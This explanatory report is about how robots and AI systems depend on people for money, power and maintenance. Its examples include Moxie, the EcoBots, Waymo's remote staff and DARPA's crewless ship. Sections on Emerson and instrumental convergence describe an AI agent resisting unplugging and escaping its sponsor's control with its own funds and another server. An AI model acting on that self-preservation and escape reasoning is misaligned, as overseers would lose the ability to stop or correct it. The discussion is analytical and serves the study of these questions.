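# How robots and AI systems depend on people for money, maintenance and supplies, and the incentives to end that dependence

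## What machines need from people and why it matters for control

Robots and AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs, spare parts, computers, and the money to pay for them. Even a machine that can run for hours without an operator may stop if nobody pays a bill. This dependence may keep such machines under human control, but it may also give their owners, their makers or the machines themselves a reason to end it.

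Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, depended on the families who bought it, its maker and its maker's investors. A company called Embodied made it and sold it for $799. The family supplied the electricity, the internet connection and most of the upkeep, which meant cleaning, charging, repair and replacement. In practice, spare parts for a robot like this come from its maker. Gizmodo reported that Moxie also needed a constant connection to cloud servers, distant computers that ran the language model behind its replies. Embodied paid for the servers, and investors funded Embodied. AppleInsider lists Intel Capital, Amazon's Alexa Fund, Sony and Toyota among the company's early backers.

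Embodied ran out of money in December 2024 after a lead investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute and the company could not find another in time, according to its *Closing FAQs*. It told customers to expect their Moxie robots to stop working, probably within days, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) added that there would be no refunds. Even robots with working motors and batteries would stop. AppleInsider blamed the cost of the language model, while Embodied blamed the failed round. Both explanations could be true, because the company had to pay for servers as long as children used the robots, and it needed investors if sales didn't cover those bills.

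### Autonomy of decision and autonomy of supply

People usually call a robot autonomous when it chooses its own actions without someone steering it. This is autonomy of decision. Autonomy of supply is a machine's ability to obtain what it needs to operate, without a person providing it. A machine can have either kind without the other.

A robot vacuum picks its own route around the furniture, and many models return to a charging dock when the battery runs low. But the dock uses household electricity that a person pays for, so the vacuum lacks energy autonomy, the ability to obtain the energy it uses without a person supplying it. A solar garden lamp has energy autonomy for years but decides only when to switch on. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had a fair amount of autonomy in both energy and decision-making. They ran on sunlight and worked out their own paths to a destination, but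 nobody could replace a worn part, so they could operate only as long as their hardware lasted.

The gap is wide in software. An AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, may work through a long programming task with nobody watching, but it still depends on a sponsor for its processors and electricity. In this report, a sponsor is whoever pays an AI system's running costs. The sponsor is often also the operator, the person or organisation that runs the machine and supplies what it needs. With Moxie, the family and the company split the operator's job, and the family's part turned out to be less important.

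Supply also comes in pieces. A system that gathers all its own energy but rents its computing stops when the rent does.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The thought that whoever feeds a machine controls it has a precise form in sociology. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person "powerful" without saying over whom. X may dominate Y and take orders from Z, so power has to be a property of the relation. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

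P(A over B) = D(B on A)
P(B over A) = D(A on B)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. In Emerson's example, a house builder depends more on a loan agency the more he wants the house and the fewer other lenders there are. Each side usually wants something from the other, so A's power advantage is B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. The paper doesn't provide a way to calculate these quantities. Emerson specified only whether each variable raises or lowers dependence, and left how the two combine to be determined by observation.

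He also thought that lopsided relations are unstable. The stronger party uses its advantage, which gives the weaker one a reason to change the terms. Where A is strong and B is weak, the definitions allow exactly four changes that restore balance:

- B comes to want less of what A controls.
- B finds other sources, as builders do when a new lender opens.
- A comes to want more of what B provides. Among people, B often brings this about by giving A status.
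- A loses its alternatives to B, typically because B joins forces with the others who depend on A. Emerson's illustration is organised labour.

He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which B learns to mind A's demands less but the imbalance between them doesn't change.

Emerson wrote about people and groups, and only part of his theory applies to machines. Power in his sense is influence, where B gives in to A's demand because of what A could withhold. The owner of a robot vacuum can only stop it, so for most machines in use, control over supplies amounts to an off switch. A machine can be influenced in Emerson's sense only if it considers the possible loss of its supplies when choosing what to do. The four changes still apply to machines, and they can happen without anyone intending them. A more efficient robot needs less, and a second charging network gives it another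 source of electricity. A firm that has dismissed the staff who once did the work wants its machine more and has fewer alternatives to it.

People can control an AI agent by withholding money or supplies only if it can't get them elsewhere. Suppose an agent runs on one rented server at $10 a day, and its sponsor pays by card. If the sponsor cancels the card, the agent stops. But if the agent has $300 that it can spend by itself, and a second company rents out an equivalent server for $11 a day, the agent can move there and run for another 27 days. If it also earns $11 a day, it can keep running indefinitely. The first server company loses most of its control too, because leaving it costs the agent only an extra $1 a day.

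Control can also fail because the supplier depends on the system. Suppose the agent no longer has the $300 or the second company, but it now handles every order in the sponsor's business, and a day without it costs $5,000. The sponsor can still cancel the card but will be reluctant to do so. In Emerson's terms, the sponsor's greater dependence on the agent gives the agent more power, whether or not it ever uses that power. Control by supply therefore requires a supplier that can afford to stop and a system that has no other source. When several companies sell the same thing, they must also agree to withhold it. Both server companies, for example, would have to refuse the agent, forming what Emerson calls a coalition.

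### The owner's incentive

People cost money and are slow, so owners have a reason to make their machines less dependent on people, whatever goals the machines might have.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) examined one kind of human labour, the checking and approving of what an AI system proposes. A Tool AI produces answers that people then act on, as when a map program suggests a route to a driver. An Agent AI acts by itself. Some people had proposed keeping advanced AI in the tool role for safety. Branwen expected this arrangement to break down, partly because systems that can act also learn better, and partly for the economic reason that human review slows them down. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can become. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision made with a trading program, improving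 the program can never more than double the speed of those decisions.

The pressure to remove people grows as the machine improves. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 50 of machine work and 50 of human checking. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 55 minutes, 50 of them human checking. Removing the person then makes it eleven times faster.

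Branwen supports this with several cases, which are more suggestive than conclusive. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, on Branwen's account, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. The US Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones. Branwen grants that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, similarly argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

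The argument assumes that a person costs more than the machinery that would replace them, that the machine does the job well enough, and that an owner who keeps the person on loses out to competitors. Where all three hold, the argument applies to the people who plug in, clean and repair machines as well as to those who approve decisions.

The incentive to end this dependence has a limit. Saving a cleaner's wages gives an owner a reason to want a machine that needs no cleaner, but not one that needs no owner. By Emerson's equations, the cleaners lose power and the owner gains it, so the machine still depends on people, but on fewer of them. Makers may even prefer dependence, since a robot that works only through its maker's servers ties the customer to the maker.

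### The machine's own reason

The other argument for independence starts from the system's own goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and, as he wrote in a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. So it acquires the subgoal of getting more of both. It also has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games.

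Money and energy are here instrumental goals: things sought because they help with almost any other goal. The reasoning rests on a model from economics in which an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ p(outcome | a) × U(outcome),

where U scores how well each outcome serves the goal and p is the probability that the action brings it about. Extra money or computing lengthens the list of possible actions and removes none, so the best action on the longer list is at least as good as the best on the shorter one. This holds for almost any U. It doesn't show that getting the resources is worth what the getting costs.

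Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and stated it more carefully. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, without having any drive to file. He thought that even a modest goal could justify endless acquisition if an agent gave up nothing to acquire more. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count. But where acquiring resources takes a lot, or where rivals of similar strength already hold them, Bostrom allowed that an agent may not find it worthwhile. An AI agent today is much closer to this second case, because it would have to earn its money and other people already own the servers.

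Bostrom also remarks that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. In the same way, an agent should gain little from having its own money or supplies if its sponsor always provides them, but a lot if the sponsor threatens to stop. If so, the threat that gives the sponsor control also gives a goal-directed system its best reason to look for another source. Emerson makes a similar claim about lopsided relations between people.

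This argument applies to a real system to the extent that the system has goals that reach into the future, can foresee the effects of its actions, and has consistent preferences. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a reason to expect consistent preferences. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, so a system able to improve itself would remove the flaw. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. His analysis mainly concerns a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means and ends far better than any human.

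The conclusion is in dispute even for idealised agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found biases toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving the agent's present desires, among others. But he concluded that nobody should give better than even odds that such an agent would choose to acquire resources. At least one critic has replied that his models contain no action that resembles gathering resources now to use later. If so, he could hardly have found a bias toward it with them. The objection looks serious, since the thesis is that agents will try to put themselves in a better position for later.

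Companies train today's AI agents to carry out instructions. Whether these agents seek money, computing power or their own continued operation when nobody asked them to is an empirical question, which none of this settles. Taken far enough, the owner's and the machine's reasons for ending dependence on people would lead to software that earns enough to cover its own costs (see "AI agents with their own wallets") and to machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without human labour (see "How many people AI systems need to keep existing").

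### Four questions to ask of any machine

The incentives to end this dependence vary a lot from one machine to the next, and four questions help show the differences. Robot vacuums from Neato, a discontinued American brand, are a simple first example.

1. What does the system need? The vacuums needed electricity and upkeep, plus a cloud service for anything beyond basic cleaning.

2. Who supplies it? The household supplied the electricity. The servers came from Vorwerk, the parent company, which closed the brand in 2023 and promised to run the cloud for five more years. According to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*, it took over a team of 14 people in Milan to do so.

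3. What happens when supply stops? In October 2025 Vorwerk announced the shutdown, about three years early. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* quotes the company's reason, that security standards and regulations had moved on, and lists the losses: cleaning schedules, remote starts and no-go zones. The vacuums would still clean when somebody pressed the button. Owners who ran them through Home Assistant, a separate home-automation program, might have expected to escape. They did not, because, as Home Assistant's *Neato cloud is about to be disabled* (2025) warned, its link to the vacuums would stop working along with Vorwerk's cloud.

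4. Who gains if the need ends? Here it was the owners, who started a petition, with a target of 5,000 signatures, for an open-source solution that would let them keep the vacuums going themselves. The vacuums had no stake in the matter. An AI agent with a goal of its own might.

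## Robots built to gather their own fuel

Robots have recharged themselves since about 1950. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled machines he called tortoises, which steered by light. When a tortoise's battery ran low, it drove into a lit hutch with a charger inside. In the early 1960s engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University built the Hopkins Beast, which rolled through the laboratory's corridors, felt along the wall for a socket and plugged itself in.

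Both machines still depended on whoever paid for the electricity, as a robot vacuum does when it returns to its dock. *Artificial Metabolism*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, raises this objection to any robot that drives back to a base to recharge, because it can't replenish its energy "without a human in the loop". The three researchers also worked in Bristol, half a century after Walter, and wanted a robot that could run on food from its surroundings. Solar panels had already given the Mars rovers energy autonomy, but they don't work in places without sunlight, such as sewers.

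### SlugBot

*SlugBot* (Kelly, Holland and Melhuish, 2000) describes the group's first goal as a robot predator that would live on farmland, catch slugs and ferment them into biogas, its only source of energy. Slugs were suitable prey because they are slow, have no shell and can number up to 200 per square metre in a field of winter wheat.

According to the University of the West of England's *SlugBot* page, driving a heavy machine over soft ground would have used too much energy, so the robot had a 1.5-metre arm to search the area around it, and the fermentation tank was to stay in one place. The robot used a camera and red light to find slugs, which appear bright under that light while plants appear dark. Stones appear bright too, so the software rejected any patch that was too round. The robot would carry the slugs to the tank, a fuel cell would turn gas from the tank into electricity,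 and the robot would charge its battery there.

The group built the slug-hunting robot but never got it to run on slugs. According to the University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, by May 2001 the prototype could find plastic slugs in the laboratory and "almost collect" them, but it could not find its way back to a tank. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* gives a more favorable account of the catching but reports that the planned gas system would never have produced enough energy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* adds that nobody had worked out how to break down so much animal protein and fat, and that the microbes would also have needed some starch or "the odd leaf."

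### How a microbial fuel cell moves a robot

The group then turned to the microbial fuel cell, which makes electricity directly from bacteria as they feed. In the later Bristol robots it worked like this:

1. Food goes into a closed chamber of bacteria, which break it down.
2. This frees electrons. Many bacteria would normally pass them to oxygen, but the chamber has none, so the electrons end up on an electrode, the anode. Some bacteria touch the anode directly, while others release chemicals that carry the electrons to it.
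3. The electrons flow through a wire to a second electrode, the cathode. This flow is the electric current. Hydrogen ions, also left over from the food, cross a membrane to the same place.
4. At the cathode, the electrons and hydrogen ions combine with oxygen from the air to form water.
5. The current slowly charges a bank of capacitors, components that store electricity and can release it quickly.
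6. When the voltage reaches an upper threshold, a circuit connects the capacitors to the motors. The robot moves for a few seconds until the voltage drops to a lower threshold, and then it stands still while they recharge.

The researchers call this stop-and-go operation "pulsed behaviour". It was unavoidable because eight cells together couldn't keep even a small motor turning. A single cell produced about 20 microwatts (millionths of a watt) on average, according to *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006).

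### EcoBot I, II and III

EcoBot I weighed 960 grams and ran on refined sugar, which E. coli bacteria broke down in eight cells. It had no battery. The University of the West of England's *EcoBot I* page reports that it charged for 30 seconds, moved for two, and covered 80 centimetres toward a light in 20 minutes. An earlier food-powered robot, Stuart Wilkinson's Gastronome, had needed 18 hours of charging for 15 minutes of movement. EcoBot I's cells delivered about 37 joules, 1.56% of the energy available to them, as Ieropoulos and colleagues calculated. (A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre.)

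But the robot still depended on a laboratory for two manufactured chemicals, one to carry electrons out of the bacteria and another, ferricyanide, to take them up at the cathode. Both wore out, and a robot can't gather more of either outdoors.

EcoBot II needed neither chemical. Its bacteria, a mixture of species from sewage sludge, could digest many foods and make their own electron carriers, and its cathodes used oxygen from the air. The researchers first drained the eight cells through a resistor to a low baseline, so that the energy for the run would come from the flies and not from food already in the sludge. They then put one dead fly in each cell. Besides driving toward a light, the robot measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio to a computer.

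Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues report in *Artificial symbiosis* that their robot took six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In the longer trials, they ran it until it stopped for good, after 11 days on average and 12 at most. By then it had travelled about two metres.

In the 2006 paper's results, the robot moved 150 times in 264 hours, or about once every hour and three quarters. These results don't support the abstract, which has the robot moving and transmitting about every 14 minutes for 12 days. The 14-minute figure probably comes from the six-hour runs, when the flies were fresh.

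People also tended the robot during those 11 days. They had supplied the flies, and for about the first five days they moistened the cathodes every morning with artificial seawater. The cells needed a little rainwater each week too. Ieropoulos and colleagues claim only a "partial form of energetic autonomy", which seems fair.

EcoBot III, finished in 2010, was an attempt to automate the feeding and cleaning. It had 48 cells in two tiers and ran on a steel track inside a heated enclosure, between a dispenser of liquid sewage and a supply of tap water. A pump moved digested food to the cells, and overflow from the upper tier fed the lower one. Once a day another pump pushed the solid waste into a litter tray. *The Engineer* reported that one cell could sustain at most 50 watts, evidently a mistake for 50 microwatts, which would give about 2.4 milliwatts for all 48. The robot used only 1% of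 the energy in its food, according to Edwards (2010) in *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut*.

EcoBot III ran for seven days before one of its pumps broke. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) reports that this "mechanical failure required human intervention". The robot came closer to feeding itself than its predecessors, but only in an enclosure where people had installed the track and filled the dispensers. It also had more moving parts that could break than earlier EcoBots did.

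### An energy budget for EcoBot II

The measurements in the 2006 paper by Melhuish and colleagues can be used to work out what EcoBot II had enough energy to do. The first four rows below come from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Short run on flies | Long run on flies |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the flies | 676 J | 701 J |
| Energy delivered to the robot | 2.67 J | 9.5 J |
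| Duration | 6.2 hours | 264 hours |
| Moves | 42 | 150 |
| Average power | 120 microwatts | 10 microwatts |
| Energy per move | 0.064 J | 0.063 J |
| Time between moves | 9 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

Each move, including the temperature reading and radio message, used the same amount of energy in both runs. The average energy supply was twelve times lower in the longer run because the flies were running out, so the robot kept working but waited longer between moves.

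Each burst of movement used 0.063 joules over two to three seconds, or about 25 milliwatts. The robot's fresh cells together supplied 0.12 milliwatts, enough to keep it moving about 0.5% of the time. Moving continuously would have taken around 1,700 fresh cells. At 78 grams each, they would have weighed about 130 kilograms, while the whole robot weighed less than one kilogram.

Better engineering could have helped. In laboratory tests, similar cells turned about 16% of a fly's energy into electricity over four weeks, compared with 1.35% in the robot's long run. Ieropoulos and colleagues also thought that changing the timing of the charging circuit might improve performance tenfold. Even with that improvement, the robot would have stood still about 95% of the time when given fresh food.

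A robot that has to find its own food has even less energy to spare. EcoBot II travelled two metres on eight flies, or 25 centimetres per fly. To keep going by hunting, it would have had to find another fly every 25 centimetres and catch it without using any extra energy. A trap makes more sense than hunting, and the group suggested a scented one that needs no electricity.

Moving usually takes most of a robot's energy. Magnus Egerstedt, who designed the SlothBot, a slow robot for monitoring the environment, says in the World Economic Forum's *Meet the ‘Slothbot’, that's monitoring the environment very, very slowly* (2019) that moving uses much more energy than "sensing or thinking". This holds for a robot with very little thinking to do. EcoBot II steered with two light sensors wired crosswise to its motors, so it needed no computer to find its way. Adding a small 5-watt computer to recognise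 objects with a camera would take 200 times as much power as the robot used during a burst, and about 40,000 times what its fresh cells supplied. A robot like this could gather enough energy to crawl but far too little to run a modern AI model.

The University of the West of England's *Energy Autonomy* page compares one of the group's microbial fuel cells, which weighed 100 grams and cost about £3, with an AA battery that weighed 25 grams, cost 30 pence and held over 100 times as much energy. The battery's 4.2 watt-hours, or about 15,000 joules, could in theory run EcoBot II for 48 years at the pace of its long trial, although the battery would lose its charge on its own long before then. The group argues that a fuel cell can keep working for as long as its bacteria stay alive, possibly for years, if food keeps coming in and waste keeps going out. That is a good argument for using fuel cells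 in a sensor sitting in a stream of sewage, but a weaker one for using them in a robot that has to look for its food.

### EATR and fuel from plants

Burning plants yields far more power than feeding them to bacteria. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a project to develop a ground robot that would burn plants for fuel, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR). The aim was to avoid having soldiers bring fuel to robots on long missions, often by truck along roads that an enemy can attack. A small company called Robotic Technology led the work, and Cyclone Power Technologies was to provide the engine.

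The plan was for a robotic arm to cut and collect plants, which a furnace would burn to make steam. The steam would drive an engine that charged the batteries running the vehicle. Because the fire was outside the engine's cylinders, the machine could also burn conventional fuels. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) described EcoBot III's fuel cells as too slow and inefficient to appeal to a project like EATR. But Edwards notes that the cells can digest things that hardly burn, such as waste water.

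Robotic Technology estimated that 150 pounds (68 kilograms) of vegetation would take the vehicle 100 miles, or about 2.4 kilometres per kilogram. A rough calculation suggests this was possible. Dry plant matter holds around 15 million joules per kilogram. If a small steam engine turned a tenth of that into motion, the vehicle would have about 600 joules for each metre, roughly what a one-tonne vehicle needs on rough ground. But fresh grass is mostly water and would give much less. The estimate also seems to leave out finding, cutting and drying the plants, which is the difficult part for a robot.

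EATR's makers designed it to burn plants. News reports in 2009 wrongly said it would feed on human remains, and the makers pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime. The project seems to have produced only an engine and some of the software. No complete EATR that found, cut and burned its own fuel ever appeared in public.

If the robot had worked, the army would have gained the most. Fewer soldiers would have had to drive fuel trucks, and the robot would still have needed mechanics and orders. The army had the same incentive as the owner in the previous section, with supply crews in place of the cleaner.

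### Robots that take parts or change batteries

Machines need replacement parts as well as energy. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University published work in *Science Advances* on "robot metabolism", their term for a robot growing or repairing itself with parts from its surroundings or from other robots. Their modules are motorised bars that lengthen and shorten, with magnets at both ends. Separate bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes, which then folded into three-dimensional ones. One robot, a four-sided pyramid, picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster.

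The word "metabolism" is a little too strong here. An animal breaks its food down and builds something new from it, whereas these robots can use only finished modules of their own kind. People made each bar, with its motor, electronics and battery, and charged it. The work shows how a robot could replace a broken part without a mechanic, as long as someone supplies the spares. The separate question of how many of its own parts a machine could make, known as closure, is covered in "How many people AI systems need to keep existing".

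Robots that change their own batteries are closer to commercial use. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its factory humanoid, Walker S2, walking up to a rack, removing a used battery from its back and inserting a charged one. The swap takes about three minutes, and a second battery keeps the robot switched on throughout. Its owner can run it through the night without a worker to change the batteries. People still supply the batteries, rack, electricity and repairs, much as they did for Walter's tortoise, but Walker S2 loses far less working time to charging.

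### Energy as a limit

Energy mostly limited what robots that gathered their own fuel could do. The EcoBots became independent of the electricity grid mainly by needing very little energy, and needing less is the first of Emerson's four ways to correct an unbalanced relationship. EcoBot II could go 11 days on eight flies because it did almost nothing in that time. Walker S2, by contrast, can do a factory job but stops within hours if nobody powers its battery rack.

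Most owners want the work done, so they'll use mains power wherever it's available. Gathering fuel makes sense only where cables and people can't easily go and a slow machine is good enough, as in a sewer or on a polluted lake. The Bristol researchers have moved towards such uses. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) presents a soft mouth and an artificial stomach for robots that would feed on matter in the water around them.

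Such a robot would be harder to stop by withholding energy, because nobody controls the supply of pond scum. It would still need people to fund and repair it. EcoBot III received €320,000 from the European Union, according to CORDIS's *Waste powers autonomous robots*. It stopped while sewage was still available because a pump had broken and the robot couldn't fix it. Companies with fleets of vehicles pay for this kind of upkeep every day.

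## Driverless taxis and a crewless ship: paying people for upkeep or designing it away

A taxi company pays drivers and a navy pays sailors, so both could save money with vehicles that need nobody aboard. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, removed the driver from its taxis but pays other people to look after them. DARPA, which had also funded the plant-burning EATR, set out to build a ship that could operate without human help for up to a year.

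### The people behind a car with no driver

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how much their self-driving vehicles depended on remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the replies. Waymo wrote that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 paid rides a week. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. No other company in the inquiry used remote staff overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

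When a car's software runs into something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of agents, who give advice but don't steer. The question may be whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle, and a free agent answers within seconds. The software stays in control while it waits and can reject the advice. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. A more experienced team, all of it in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks. This team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo wrote that nobody had ever used it outside training.

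The cars should stop safely if they lose remote help. Waymo wrote that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave a similar answer. The companies' accounts suggest that remote workers matter more for keeping the fleet moving than for keeping it safe. The report from Senator Markey's office calls the workers' role "important and little-understood", and Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

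The remote agents do only a small part of the work. Waymo's letter and news reports describe many other jobs:

- Mechanics repair the cars, and "service specialists" get them ready for passengers, which presumably includes cleaning them and plugging them in.
- Electricians build and maintain the chargers, while guards and facilities managers look after the depots.
- A towing company hauls away cars that lose power on the road, as The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* reports.
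- Gig workers, who take short paid jobs through an app, close doors that passengers have left open.

Waymo's current cars have no motors to close their doors, and they won't drive with a door open. In early 2026, a driver for the delivery company DoorDash posted a screenshot of an offer in Atlanta of $6.25 to close a Waymo door, plus $5 for proof. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed that this was a trial in a joint statement to 404 Media for its article *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. In Los Angeles, the job pays $20 to $24, according to InsideEVs.

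A taxi driver does many of these jobs between fares, and nobody puts a price on them. The driver shuts the door, wipes the seat, fills the tank and takes the car to the garage when it makes a strange noise. Without a driver, somebody has to make a separate trip to the car even to close a door.

### What a remote worker costs per car

A vehicle-hour is one car in the fleet for one hour. The cost of remote help for each vehicle-hour is

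hourly cost of one remote worker ÷ number of cars per worker.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures as the letter, 70 agents and 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. The table below uses a guess of $30 an hour for a remote worker, including taxes and supervision, which is probably too high for the agents in the Philippines. The last column adds the cost of depot work, assuming each car needs one hour of cleaning, charging and repair a day, also at $30. That is $1.25 per vehicle-hour over 24 hours.

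| Cars per remote worker | Remote help per vehicle-hour | Saved by doubling the number of cars per worker | Remote help plus depot work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $15.00 | $31.25 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $7.50 | $16.25 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $4.25 |
| 43 (Waymo, February 2026) | $0.70 | $0.35 | $1.95 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $0.15 | $1.55 |
| 286 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $1.35 |

The first row is roughly a taxi with a driver. Moving to 43 cars per worker saves $29.30 per vehicle-hour, or almost 98% of the cost. Removing the remote workers would save the remaining 70 cents. In the final row, Waymo's fleet has grown to 20,000 cars with 70 agents still on duty. The remote workers would then cost 10 cents per vehicle-hour, which is the most that removing them could save. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants a fleet of that size, up from roughly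 4,000 in October 2026.

The table includes cars parked at a depot as well as those carrying passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger, so remote help for each hour of paid driving probably costs more than double the figure in the table. The cost per ride is easier to estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Over 400,000 rides, each ride uses about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time, which costs about 88 cents.

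As fewer workers remain, removing them saves less and their work gets harder to automate. Waymo wrote that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. The software has presumably learned to handle the common questions first, which leaves people with the unusual ones, and with angry passengers and police officers. Depot work also makes up more of the remaining cost. At 43 cars per worker, depot work already costs more than remote help under these assumptions, so an owner who wanted to save money would look for savings in cleaning before trying to replace the last 70 agents. This is the effect Branwen described with Amdahl's law, applied to money instead of time.

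The saving per car from removing remote workers shrinks, but a bigger fleet multiplies it. At 70 cents per vehicle-hour, remote help costs about $18 million a year for 3,000 cars and about $123 million for 20,000. Better software costs about the same to write for either fleet, so a large company may still save money by removing workers who cost very little per car.

Cars can also all need help at once. When a power cut in San Francisco put the traffic lights out, Waymo cars sat in intersections and sent requests for help, InsideEVs reports, and some passengers walked off, leaving doors ajar. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, but if a tenth of the fleet needed help in the same minute, 70 agents would face 300 requests. Waymo therefore has to hire enough agents for bad days or build cars that can manage longer without an answer.

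### A ship that nobody repairs

DARPA started its No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme in 2020 and described cheap maintenance for many ships as a critical part of the design problem (DARPA, 2020). The programme's vessel, USX-1 Defiant, is 55 metres long and weighs 240 metric tons empty. A team led by Serco designed and built it under a contract worth up to $68.5 million, according to Naval News' *DARPA’s NOMARS program looks to chart a course for future uncrewed vessels*.

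The US Navy's earlier uncrewed ships, such as Ranger, were converted commercial vessels. Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* recounts that sailors still went along on their voyage across the Pacific in 2023 to make sure everything ran properly. For Defiant, DARPA required that nobody ever be on board at sea, even during refuelling.

That rule removes the beds, the kitchen, the life-support systems and the corridors. The ship only has to be wide enough for its largest piece of equipment, and a larger share of its weight can be cargo. *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, DARPA's running log of the trials, lists lower cost, smaller size and better performance in rough seas among the advantages DARPA hopes for. A ship without doors and passageways for a crew should also be harder for an enemy to tamper with.

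But the rule also removes the engineer who would fix a broken pump, and reliability becomes "the new hardest problem", according to the log. Defiant's designers answered it with spare capacity. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls the approach "graceful degradation". Machines may break and stay broken, as long as enough others still work after a year at sea for the ship to meet all its requirements at 15 knots or more. The design has several generators and large backup batteries. Software that the builders compare to a "digital chief engineer" monitors the ship's condition.

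A simple calculation shows how spares can replace repairs, and what they cost. Suppose a ship has ten essential systems and that one unit of each has a 70% chance of lasting a year. Both numbers are only illustrative. If the ship carries *m* units of each and needs only one of them to work, the chance that all ten systems still work after a year is

(1 − 0.3^m)^10.

| Units of each system | Chance that all ten systems last a year |
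|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 92% |

Serco told Naval News that it was aiming for 90% reliability at sea for a year. If that means a nine-in-ten chance of getting through the year, this imaginary ship would need four of everything. With sturdier units that each had a 90% chance of lasting the year, two of each would be enough. Either way, the owner buys extra machinery in advance to avoid having a mechanic on board.

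The formula assumes that units fail independently. Four generators are no better than one if the same faulty software shuts them all down, or if they all feed a single electrical network that fails. Much of the later work on Defiant has gone into such shared systems. After its first voyages, the ship spent the winter of 2025–26 in Long Beach for engineering changes, and in March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery-control software. In November 2026 the company Arc announced that it would supply a "self-healing" electrical system that can detect faults and recover from them without human help. According to Arc's press release in Seapower, *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), operators will also be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to take a technician.

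Spare capacity can't replace fuel, because the ship is certain to use it up. Refuelling at sea normally takes people on both ships to handle the lines and hoses. DARPA kept the usual procedure for the crew of the supply ship and automated the other side:

1. The uncrewed ship passes a line to the supply ship.
2. A refuelling probe crosses and connects to a receiver on the uncrewed ship.
3. The supply ship pumps the fuel.

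DARPA first tested refueling uncrewed ships at sea in 2024, using two older ones, Ranger and Mariner. Both had people aboard, but DARPA says none of them took part on the receiving side. In September 2025, Defiant did the same test off Port Hueneme, California, with nobody aboard. Both tests used water instead of fuel and showed that the connection works, although the supply ship still needed a crew.

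### What Defiant has done at sea

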